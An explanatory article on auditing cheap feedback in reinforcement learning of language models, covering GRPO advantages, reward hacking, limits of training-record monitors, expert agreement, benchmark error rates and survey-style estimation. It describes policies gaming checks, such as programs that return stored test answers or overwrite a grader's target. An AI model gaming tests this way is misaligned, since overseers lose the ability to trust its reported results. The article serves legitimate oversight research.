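# Rare expert audits and gold-standard items as checks on cheap feedback in AI training

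## What audits and gold items check

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains an AI model by scoring its outputs and updating the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text. A training run produces many outputs, so the scores have to come from a cheap source. This can be a person who spends a minute on each answer, a *reward model* (a second network trained to predict what such people would prefer), or a short list of automatic tests. All of these make mistakes. Audits and gold items are two ways to catch the mistakes, using a small number of more expensive and more trustworthy judgments.

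*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training loop with a reward model. The model being trained, called the *policy* because it is in effect a rule that gives each possible output a probability, receives a prompt and writes an output. The reward model scores the output, and training adjusts the policy's parameters slightly based on the score. The loop then repeats with the next batch of prompts, often for thousands of batches or more.

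Suppose the prompt asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the cheap feedback is a suite of three tests, each a list with its expected result. A program that sorts correctly will pass, but so will one that stores the three expected results and returns whichever one fits. Both earn a reward of 1, while a program that crashes earns 0. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training on tasks with larger loopholes. In one task, the policy's program can define the function that the grader runs as its test. In another, the program is supposed to reach a target number by arithmetic, but it can overwrite the target with the value of its own expression. Human feedback has gaps too, since a rater with only a minute may well approve a long, confident answer with a wrong figure in its fourth paragraph.

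An *accepted error* is an output that the cheap feedback approves but a proper check would reject. Several papers call this a hack, though it need not be intentional. An *expert verdict* is the result of the proper check and is treated as ground truth. It may come from a specialist or from a stronger automatic check, such as a full test suite. An *audit* means getting an expert verdict on an output that the cheap feedback has already scored. A *gold item* is an item with a known answer, placed in a rater's queue to test the rater.

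### How the update reinforces an accepted error

Most of these training methods follow a *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the average reward fastest. If the whole output counts as one action, the formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J$ for the average reward, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$. The average is over prompts and outputs sampled from the policy. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes $y$ more likely. The *advantage* $A$ measures how much better $y$ scored than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the output's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger advantage in either direction changes it more. Whether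 an output is correct affects the update only through the reward.

Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Older ones trained another large network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops that network, samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, and uses the group's own average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

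*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) spells out the case where a checker gives only 0 or 1. If two of four programs for the sorting prompt pass the three tests, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. An expert would pass only one of the four, which would make the mean 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43.

| Program | Reward from tests | Advantage | Reward from expert | Advantage |
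|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sorts the list | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B: returns stored results | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C: crashes | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: sorts in the wrong order | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the tests, the update raises the probability of B as strongly as that of A. If A is missing and B is the only one of the four outputs to pass, B's advantage rises to +1.73, because the three failures lower the group's average. Li and colleagues give the general expression for the advantage of an accepted error among $k$ passes in a group of $K$ as $\sqrt{(K-1)(K-k)/(Kk)}$. (They use the sample standard deviation, so their figures for this group are slightly smaller: 0.87 with two passes and 1.5 with one.) The advantage is largest when few outputs pass and falls to zero when all of them do, since no output is then above average. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division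 by the standard deviation. The advantages in the second column of numbers then become +0.5 and −0.5, with the same signs.

Rewarding two outputs equally need not keep their probabilities in proportion. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training on automatic checks. Here $p_G$ is the probability that the policy produces a correct output, $p_H$ is the probability that it produces an error the check accepts, and $p=p_G+p_H$ is the total probability of acceptance. The average reward measures only $p$. In the paper's simplest example, a prompt has one correct output, one accepted error and one rejected output, each with its own adjustable score. The logarithm of $p_H/p_G$ then changes at the rate $(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$. Whichever accepted output the policy already favors therefore gains on the other, because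 the policy samples it more often and so training reinforces it more often.

In that example, if correct outputs have 20% of the probability and accepted errors have 30%, both grow at first, the errors about twice as fast. If correct outputs have 20% and accepted errors have 70%, there is little rejected probability left for either to take over. The errors keep growing and the correct outputs shrink, but total acceptance still rises, so anyone who watches the reward sees steady progress. Moya and colleagues show that, in general, correctness falls whenever the loss from a rising share of errors among accepted outputs, $q$, outweighs the gain from rising total acceptance, $p$. This happens when $p\dot q>(1-q)\dot p$, where a dot means rate of change.

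The example does not show that cheap feedback always ends badly. If correct outputs start ahead, the same formula favors them. The example also reflects one way of parameterizing a policy, which, according to the paper, a neural network may not share. But the bad case did occur in the paper's language-model experiment, where each prompt carried a hint that led to an accepted error. Plain GRPO ended with 99.4% of outputs accepted and 2.2% correct.

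When the reward model is learned, this pattern is called *over-optimization*. The reward model's score keeps rising while quality, judged some other way, peaks and then declines. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy scores higher on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. He cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

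### What each check can reach

A wrong answer can get a high reward for several reasons. The rater may have been careless, the reward model may have learned the wrong pattern from careful ratings, or the test suite may omit the case that matters. The policy may also have moved to a kind of output that nobody had in mind when they collected the ratings or wrote the tests. These faults need different remedies, such as retraining or replacing a rater, repairing a test suite, or lowering the probability of an output, and fixing one fault does not fix the others.

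A gold item tests only the rater. Its text and answer are fixed in advance, so if the rater's answer differs from the known one, that is evidence about the rater's skill or attention on that kind of item. The comparison doesn't involve the current policy or the reward model. Gold items don't apply where a test suite supplies the reward, because there is no rater to test.

A rater can get fifty out of fifty gold items right and still approve a wrong proof. This can happen even to a careful rater if the gold items were made before the policy drifted toward wrong proofs that persuade attentive people. The perfect score then doesn't show whether the rater can catch those proofs.

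Running stored items through the reward model also tests it, but only on old outputs. The policy changes with every update, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. Its iterative version of GRPO therefore keeps retraining the reward model on fresh samples, with 10% of historical data mixed in.

In an audit, an expert judges an output that the policy has just written. The verdict shows whether that output is good. Comparing the verdict with the reward tests the reward model or test suite on the policy's current outputs, and if a rater has rated the same output, comparing the verdict with that rating tests the rater too. But an audit doesn't show where an error came from. If the reward model scored a wrong answer highly, someone still has to show raters that answer to learn whether they would have made the same mistake.

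Audits are also spread thinly across raters. Four hundred audits across two hundred raters average two per rater, which is enough to learn very little about any one of them. If one item in every twenty is a gold item, a rater who completes three hundred items is checked fifteen times. This is a good reason to keep gold items even where audits are in place.

Human raters and trained policies also respond differently to checks. A rater who knows that some items are gold, but can't tell which, has a reason to take care over all of them even before any penalty. Policy-gradient updates depend only on the rewards received, so in a group that no audit touches, an accepted error gets the same positive advantage it would get if audits did not exist. Economists who write about deterrence assume a person who weighs the chance of being caught. Whether rare audits change a policy's behavior as they would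 change that person's depends on the arithmetic of the updates.

### Why more cheap feedback cannot stand in for an audit

A less expensive option is to collect more of the cheap feedback, which works for some errors. If raters make random errors, averaging several ratings of the same output will mostly cancel them. But if raters share a mistake, the average converges on that mistake, and adding raters only makes it look more certain. The two reward models in the split-data experiment also have this limit, since both learned from the same collection of preferences.

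Moya and colleagues formalize this point as three impossibility results. Let $R(x,y)=1$ when the automatic check, which they call the verifier, accepts output $y$ on prompt $x$, and let $c(x,y)=1$ when the output is correct. An accepted error has $R=1$ and $c=0$. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, so $c\le R$. A *compatible assignment* of correctness is any way of marking outputs right or wrong that satisfies this inequality.

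The training record holds every prompt, output and verifier label so far, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. That is more than most developers log. It leaves out only information about correctness beyond the verifier's labels.

A monitor that reads the whole training record can't tell whether any accepted outputs are wrong. To see why, we can compare a world where every accepted output is correct with one where some are wrong, starting training in both from the same policy with the same random choices. Both runs draw the same prompt and sample the same output, and the verifier returns the same label because its label doesn't depend on which world it is in. Both runs therefore make the same update, and the argument repeats at every later step, so the two records stay identical. An alarm computed from the record sounds in both worlds or in neither. When the monitor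 or the training uses randomness, the alarm's detection rate where errors exist equals its false-alarm rate where there are none.

Even if a monitor knows that errors exist, it cannot reliably tell which accepted outputs are wrong from the rewards and the training they produce. Flipping a compatible assignment $c_1$ on every accepted output gives $c_2=R-c_1$. For the four sorting programs, $c_1$ marks A correct and B wrong, and $c_2$ marks A wrong and B correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 under both assignments, so the advantages and the next policy are also the same. The monitor therefore makes the same guess about B under both, and that guess is wrong under exactly one. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so under at least one assignment the monitor is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than a coin flip.

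A controller that sees only the record cannot guarantee that accepted errors become rarer while correct outputs do not, even if it doesn't have to identify the errors. Moya and colleagues consider a controller that can add any correction to each update, and they require $\dot p_H<0$ for accepted errors and $\dot p_G\ge 0$ for correct outputs. Under the flipped assignment, the controller sees the same record, so it applies the same correction and the policy follows the same path. But what counted as $p_G$ under $c_1$ now counts as $p_H$, so the same quantity would have to fall under one assignment and not fall under the other.

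The last result covers a very common safeguard, a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from a reference copy of itself. The penalty limits the damage because the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ for a divergence of $K$. A divergence of 0.02, for example, allows a change of at most ten percentage points. But the penalty applies whether the change adds or removes errors, so if the policy has already improved on its reference, pulling it back can reintroduce errors.

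These results show that studying gradients or probabilities, however cleverly, can't make up for missing information about correctness. In one sense this proves little, since a record without that information can hardly reveal correctness. The assumption about false rejections matters little here, because dropping it only adds compatible assignments, and the indistinguishable pairs remain among them. The assumption of a fixed verifier matters more, because a test that an engineer adds halfway through training, after noticing programs like B, provides new information about correctness that the theorems don't cover.

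The larger caveat is that the results rule out a guarantee only across *all* compatible assignments, and some of those are absurd. One marks the program with stored results correct and the program that sorts wrong, which anyone who reads the two programs can reject. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can exclude the troublesome assignments, and that a monitor may do well on a particular task. A monitor that looks for stored answers can work because its designer knew something about what correct programs look like, but it is only as good as that knowledge. It is much less clear what knowledge a designer would supply to catch a persuasive wrong proof.

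An audit supplies the missing information. One verdict on B rules out every assignment that disagrees with it, including one member of each flipped pair. Moya and colleagues use such verdicts to build a training correction. But the unaudited outputs stay as ambiguous as before, because two assignments can agree on B and still disagree about the next program. Drawing conclusions about the unaudited outputs requires either an assumption about how they resemble the audited ones or a random choice of which outputs to audit. If an auditor picks 200 accepted outputs at random and finds 30 wrong, then about 15% of all accepted outputs are probably wrong, but the auditor still doesn't know which of the unaudited ones are. If some outputs were more likely to be selected than others, the estimate needs inverse-probability weighting, which divides each result by its chance of selection.

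## Getting expert verdicts that can serve as the standard

An audit treats the expert verdict as the truth, so a wrong verdict introduces error into every estimate and penalty based on it. Some answer keys and test suites that experts wrote and checked contain many mistakes. The way a developer collects verdicts determines how many such mistakes remain.

### How to produce a verdict

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a procedure well suited to auditing. OpenAI used it to find broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model changes an existing code base and hidden tests decide whether the change works. OpenAI trained experienced software engineers on the benchmark's purpose, the kinds of fault to look for and the edge cases, and five of them reviewed each suspect task. Each engineer formed a judgment from the task description, the tests and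 the reference solution before reading an automated pipeline's conclusions. The engineers then gave a label and a severity rating, citing concrete evidence, and escalated disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review.

Experts auditing a training output should not see its cheap rating, because they may look less hard for errors in an answer if they know the reward model scored it highly. Experts who receive only approved outputs can still infer the rating, and mixing in some rejected outputs prevents this. *From Small to Large* (2026) took a similar precaution when checking the answer keys of 612 medical questions. Most were questions that the leading models disagreed on or that all twelve tested models missed, but 60 were chosen at random from those that all twelve solved. The auditor, itself an AI model, saw the questions shuffled together, without any model's answer, and had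 to choose its own answer before rating the key.

Experts also need more time and better tools than the raters they check. Specialists need hours or days to solve a typical problem in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark discussed below, so a mathematician who gets ten minutes to check a solution can't give a verdict reliable enough for an audit. For code, the expert should run the program as well as read it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had one language model write extra tests for 11 programming tasks with weak test suites, and had another read the new tests and judge whether they fixed the weakness. The second model approved the repairs on 10 of the 11 tasks. But when the new tests were run on known correct solutions, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected a correct solution. With those tests removed, only 3 of the 11 repairs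 held up.

A second expert, who hasn't seen the first verdict, should regrade every rejection and a random share of the approvals, and a third should settle any disagreements. Regrading only the rejections would find good outputs that the first expert wrongly rejected, but not errors that the expert missed. If the grading rules change partway through, the earlier verdicts were made by a different standard. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of AI agents that spoil correct work when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake, therefore requires experts to regrade the affected sample after any change to a scoring rule. It also keeps the original labels so that others can examine the disagreements.

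### Measuring agreement between experts

The simplest measure of agreement between two experts is the share of outputs on which they give the same verdict. This makes them look more consistent than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two experts grade the same 1,000 outputs and each rejects 47, but only 17 outputs are rejected by both. They agree on 940 outputs, or 94%. But two people who each rejected 47 outputs at random would agree on about 91%.

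*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each expert uses each verdict. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is $(0.940-0.910)/(1-0.910)$, or about 0.33, which is poor. In *Asking but Missing* (2026), by comparison, two annotators who classified the faults in 150 AI responses to data queries reached 0.79 on one set of labels and 0.81 on another.

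Even within a single study, the same rate of raw agreement can give different values once corrected for chance. The experts in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* graded 60 records of agents at work. On one score, they gave identical ratings 90% of the time, and alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.72. On a classification with six categories, they also agreed 90% of the time, but kappa was 0.88, because chance produces much less agreement when six labels are about equally common. A report of expert agreement should give both the raw and corrected figures, along with how often the experts used each verdict.

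Experts can agree closely and still be wrong. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for faulty programs that AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted as correct. For each problem, they took the expected output from the consensus of eight accepted human solutions. They then checked this against a sample of 80 accepted programs for the same problem. In 125 of 729 cases, the majority output matched that of the flagged program, which meant the eight had been wrong. All but two of these cases came from a single problem, so in effect one mistake was counted 123 times. When many verdicts depend on the same reference answer, that answer is worth checking before the verdicts are counted. A policy trained on the verdicts could also learn to exploit a mistake that all the experts share.

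### When there is no single right answer

Some disagreements persist because the question has two defensible answers or leaves out something the answer depends on. A form that offers only "right" and "wrong" records these disagreements as errors. *From Small to Large* allowed five verdicts on an answer key: correct, correct but with an equally defensible alternative, ambiguous or flawed, wrong, and outdated. Among the 445 questions that divided the leading models, 60 objections to the key survived a second review. Only 4 of those keys were wrong and 2 were outdated. The other 54 questions had an equally defensible alternative or were ambiguous or flawed.

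Letting experts leave a case open also helps. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) examines questions whose answers depend on a definition in some source, and checks that source before calling any disagreement an error in the key. Of its original 80 questions, 24 stayed unresolved because neither model that reviewed them found a unique answer supported by the source. The study doesn't count these as wrong keys. It removes items with clearly invalid keys instead of converting old scores to a new answer, and its results barely change when the borderline items are excluded.

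An audit can also allow an "unresolved" verdict. If experts examine 200 outputs, reject 20 and leave 10 unresolved, the error rate is between 10% and 15%, depending on how many of the 10 count as errors. The unresolved outputs should carry no penalty, since a penalty would teach the policy to prefer one defensible answer over another for no reason.

Audits on matters of taste or values may need to measure the spread of opinion. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on a simulation by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, using ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. With a fixed budget, using a few raters on each of many items worked best for learning the majority view, while capturing the range of views required fewer items and usually more than ten raters for each. Audits of whether an answer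 offends people therefore need a different design from audits of whether a proof is valid.

### How often the accepted standard is wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, was screened unusually carefully at the start. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and kept 500. Among other things, the reviewers looked for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives the example of a test that requires the exact wording of a warning, which the developers had settled in a discussion that the model never sees.

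Many such tests got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details, such as a function name that the problem description never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description doesn't ask for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

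The 138 problems were those that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. OpenAI chose them to find out whether the remaining failures were the model's fault or the benchmark's. This sample overrepresents problems whose tests reject good solutions, because such tests make models fail. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. It could be higher, but the audit can't show how much. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* nevertheless reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. The selection also made the audit less likely to find tests that accept wrong solutions, since problems with such tests are easier to pass.

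*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows how much more common disputed answers can be among hard cases than among all cases. In VQA v2, a set of questions about images, it calls an official answer disputed if at most three of ten annotators gave it. That was true of 13% of all the questions and 53% of those that every model failed. Contrary to the study's expectation, AdVQA, which kept questions that had fooled models, had a lower share of disputed questions than VQA v2, so one can't correct for the selection of hard cases with a rule of thumb.

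Selecting suspicious cases is still a good way to find errors, but not to estimate how many there are. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Out of 5,406 questions, they examined the 69 where twelve models all gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. The key was wrong in 63, and the other six stayed unresolved. But an earlier expert review had already corrected 85 keys in the same 5,406 questions, and this selection method would have missed 51 of them.

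The figures for FrontierMath, in contrast, cover the whole benchmark. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI announced in June 2026 that it had addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The rate was 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in the hardest.

Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem when Epoch introduced the benchmark. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, also reported second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. The benchmark has changed since then, and the two reviews may not have counted the same things as errors. Still, the gap between that 5% and the later 42% suggests that the earlier reviewers missed many errors. Choosing problems at random helps avoid an unusual sample, but it doesn't help when reviewers overlook errors. The later correction began with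 an AI-assisted review that flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems before a thorough human review, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

For training, the more worrying fault is a test suite that rewards wrong solutions. Rajan measured this by having a language model write incorrect patches (changes to the code) designed to pass the existing tests. At least one such patch passed within three rounds on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.5%), and in the first round on 18.4%. A fiftieth task was dropped because its reference solution was unusable. Rajan does not report choosing the tasks at random, and all 14 with weak tests come from two of the benchmark's twelve code repositories, so the 28.5% figure is a poor guide to the other ten. Of 20 tasks drawn at random from another training set, R2E-Gym, 16 were usable, and the tests for 4 of those accepted a wrong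 patch.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure for the same benchmark. They generated additional tests for all 500 problems, ran them on patches that coding agents had submitted, and found that 26 problems (5.2%) had insufficient tests. Unlike Rajan's patches, these were not designed to beat the tests. A policy under training is somewhere between the two cases, and it moves closer to Rajan's as it learns which shortcuts earn reward.

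These rates are all per task, but an audit of training outputs measures errors per output. A task with a weak test suite may still receive mostly correct solutions. Xie and colleagues measured errors per output and found that 589 of 20,375 accepted AtCoder programs, or 2.9%, were wrong. The programs came from 106 problems, with up to 200 from each. When errors are this rare, the expert's own mistakes matter a great deal.

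### Why most rejected outputs can be innocent

Suppose 2% of approved outputs are errors, and experts catch 90% of these but wrongly reject 3% of the good outputs. In 10,000 audits, they reject 180 of the 200 errors and 294 of the 9,800 good outputs. Of the 474 outputs they reject, 62% are good, even though the experts judge 97% of the audited outputs correctly.

In general, if $e$ is the share of audited outputs that are wrong, $s$ the share of those that experts catch, and $f$ the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject, then

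$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{es}{es+(1-e)f}.$$

In the example, 38% of the experts' rejections are correct ($0.018/(0.018+0.0294)$). With the same experts, that share would be 93% at an error rate of 30% and 13% at an error rate of 0.5%. So if training removes accepted errors, the remaining rejections become less trustworthy, although the experts haven't changed.

Anyone who accepted these verdicts as correct would estimate the error rate at 4.7% instead of 2%. More of the penalties would go to good outputs than to bad ones, and careful raters would be marked wrong on gold items built from the rejections. The problem would not show in the experts' overall accuracy, which is high, but it would show in their kappa. Two independent experts with exactly these error rates would have 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.33, the same as the pair in the earlier example.

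A second review of the rejected outputs removes most of the problem. Before any review, the odds that an output is wrong are 1 to 49. Each independent rejection multiplies the odds by $s/f$, which is 30 here. One rejection makes them 30 to 49, and two make them 900 to 49, which is a 95% chance that the output is wrong.

| Who must reject the output | Errors rejected | Good outputs rejected | Innocent share | Extra reviews |
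|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 180 | 294 | 62% | 0 |
| Two independent experts | 162 | 9 | 5% | 474 |
| Two experts, with a third to settle splits | 178 | 17 | 9% | 777 |
| Two experts who share half of their false rejections | 162 | 151 | 48% | 474 |

The second expert adds less than 5% to the number of reviews. Requiring both experts to reject an output lets 18 more errors pass, and a third expert catches most of those but adds another 303 reviews. The last row of the table shows the most worrying case, where half of the false rejections come from something both experts rely on, such as a faulty reference answer. The second review then overturns only the other half, and nearly half of the outputs that remain rejected are actually correct.

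For that reason, the second review should use a different method as well as a different person. In *From Small to Large*, the second reviewer was told to defend the published key, and 11 of 136 objections were overturned. Further checks overturned a larger share, 19%, of the 729 flags raised by Xie and colleagues. They withdrew 125 when a larger pool of programs outvoted the original eight, and another 15 turned out to be rounding differences. People then examined a sample of 203 findings from a larger set that included the remaining 589, and overturned none.

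## Measuring how often the cheap feedback is wrong

Once the verdicts are trustworthy, an auditor can use them to estimate how often the cheap feedback is wrong. The simplest way is to choose outputs at random, giving each the same chance of an audit. The error rate in the audited sample then differs from the rate across all outputs only by chance, and the likely size of that difference is easy to calculate.

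### Error rates from a random sample

If $n$ random audits of approved outputs find $k$ errors, the estimated error rate is $\hat e=k/n$. Its *standard error*, roughly the typical gap between such an estimate and the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n}}.$$

The range within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate is a 95% confidence interval. Intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 30 errors in 200 audits, the estimate is 15%, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the interval runs from 10% to 20%. An interval of plus or minus $m$ takes about $1.96^2\,e(1-e)/m^2$ audits, which is about 1,225 for plus or minus 2 points in this example. Halving the width takes four times as many audits. The number of unaudited outputs hardly affects precision, so 200 audits give about as precise an estimate for a million outputs as for ten thousand.

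This formula is unreliable when errors are few. For one error in 200 audits, it gives an interval from −0.5% to 1.5%, while an exact calculation gives 0.01% to 2.8%. When the audits find no errors, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the feedback is certain to be perfect.

Even if audits find no errors, the error rate may not be zero. If the rate is $e$, the chance that $n$ audits find no errors is $(1-e)^n$, which equals 5% when $e$ is about $3/n$. By this *rule of three*, $n$ audits without an error put the rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Two hundred clean audits are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or 15,000 accepted errors in a million approved outputs.

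The same calculation gives the number of audits needed to find a rare exploit. If one approved output in a thousand uses some loophole, the chance that $n$ audits include at least one such output is $1-0.999^n$. This chance is 33% with 400 audits and reaches 95% at about 3,000. If the experts miss 10% of errors, reaching 95% takes about 3,300 audits. Finding one such output shows that the loophole exists but not how common it is, since one error in 3,000 audits is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

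These calculations assume that audits are independent and that all the outputs come from one policy, but training can violate both assumptions. Audits spread over a whole run estimate the average error rate, which may be far below the rate at the end. Outputs for the same prompt also tend to share mistakes. If an auditor checks $m$ outputs per prompt and the errors in those outputs have correlation $\rho$, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With eight outputs for each of 50 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, 400 audits give about the same precision as 89 independent ones. Auditing one output for each of 400 prompts avoids this within-prompt correlation.

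### Weighting audits by their chance of selection

Outputs sometimes have different chances of being audited. Suppose a run produces 1,000 long answers and 9,000 short ones, and the auditor checks 10% of the long ones and 2% of the short ones. Of the 100 long answers checked, 20 are wrong, as are 9 of the 180 short ones. The raw error rate is 29 in 280, or 10.4%, which overstates the rate for all 10,000 answers because long answers are overrepresented in the audit.

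Inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson introduced for sample surveys in 1952, fixes this. An error among the long answers, which each had a 1 in 10 chance of an audit, counts as 10 errors, and one among the short answers counts as 50. The total is 200 + 450 = 650 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 6.5%. In general, if output $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of being audited and $Z_i$ is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, the estimate is

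$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}}\frac{Z_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Output $i$ contributes $Z_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is $Z_i$. This holds for any nonzero probabilities the auditor chooses. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified gave 362 problems no chance of selection, so no weighting could extend its result to them.

Weighting each audited output by $1/\pi_i$, the inverse of its chance of selection, makes the estimate unstable. An error found in an output with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as a thousand errors, so finding one more or one fewer can change the estimate substantially. The number of audits can also vary by chance. If the auditor expects 400 audits but gets 430, every estimated total comes out about 7.5% too high. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ corrects for this but introduces a slight bias in small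 samples.

### Using the cheap ratings as well

So far the estimates have used only the audited outputs, although the cheap feedback has scored every output. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. They start with the average of the cheap ratings and add the average correction from the audits:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j\ \text{audited}}(Y_j-f_j).$$

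Here $f$ is 1 if the cheap feedback approves an output, $Y$ is 1 if the expert does, and $\theta$ is the share of outputs that are good. The method needs no assumption about how the cheap feedback works. If the feedback approves too many outputs, the corrections from the audited outputs are negative on average and cancel the excess. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that for a simple average, the method is the *difference estimator* from survey sampling. They extended it to many other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

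Suppose the cheap feedback has approved 80% of 10,000 outputs. An auditor checks 400 at random, and the experts overturn 60 approvals and 10 rejections. The average correction is $(10-60)/400$, or −12.5 points, so the estimate is 67.5%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.159}{400}+\frac{0.16}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.020,$$

or 2.0 points, where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the quantity in its subscript. If 320 of the 400 audited outputs were approvals, the audits alone also give 67.5%, with a standard error of 2.3 points.

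Ten thousand cheap ratings therefore reduced the standard error by only 0.3 points. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for such estimates, uses the term *effective sample size* for the number of audits that would give equal precision without the cheap ratings. Here it is about 530, so the ratings are worth about 130 more audits.

The ratings add so little because they remove only one of two sources of chance error, which is that a random sample may contain too many or too few approvals. If the sample had contained 340 approvals, with the same 60 approvals and 10 rejections overturned, the audits alone would have given 72.5%. The combined estimate would still be 67.5%, because it takes the approval rate from all 10,000 outputs. The ratings don't reduce the other source, which is chance variation in how many verdicts the experts overturn.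 With 70 disagreements in 400, that variation accounts for most of the uncertainty.

When disagreement is common enough, the full correction is worse than using the audits alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the cheap ratings by a number $\lambda$ in both parts of the formula. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the ratings, and $\lambda=1$ gives the full correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, so one can choose the value that minimizes the variance. The table compares the methods for 400 audits, of which 320 were approvals. Standard errors are in percentage points.

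| Approvals and rejections overturned | Estimated share good | Standard error, audits alone | Full correction | Best $\lambda$ | Effective sample size, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 78.5% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | about 2,600 |
| 60 and 10 | 67.5% | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | about 600 |
| 80 and 40 | 70.0% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | about 420 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance formulas for yes-or-no ratings by an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. They also show that, with such ratings and large samples, the best $\lambda$ gives the smallest variance that any estimator of this general kind can reach. The 1.9 points in the worked case is therefore close to the best that such estimators can do.

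*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's ratings and people's. At 0.4, the effective sample size is about 1.5 times the number of human labels. In the worked case the squared correlation is 0.34, although the cheap feedback agrees with the experts 82.5% of the time. Approving every item would agree with them 67.5% of the time.

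Yes-or-no ratings don't improve the estimate of how often approved outputs are wrong, because all of these outputs have the same rating. Audits found errors in 60 of 320 approved outputs, or 18.8%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. With yes-or-no ratings, only more audits can make this estimate more precise. A reward model's numerical score might help if errors are more common among approvals with lower scores.

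A simpler method also gets most of the benefit. If the auditor draws exactly 320 approvals and 80 rejections, matching the 80% approval rate, the plain average of the verdicts already has a standard error of 1.9 points. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends, based on its own experiments, starting with a simple human sample grouped by automatic score and adding further correction only where it improves the result enough to justify the extra effort.

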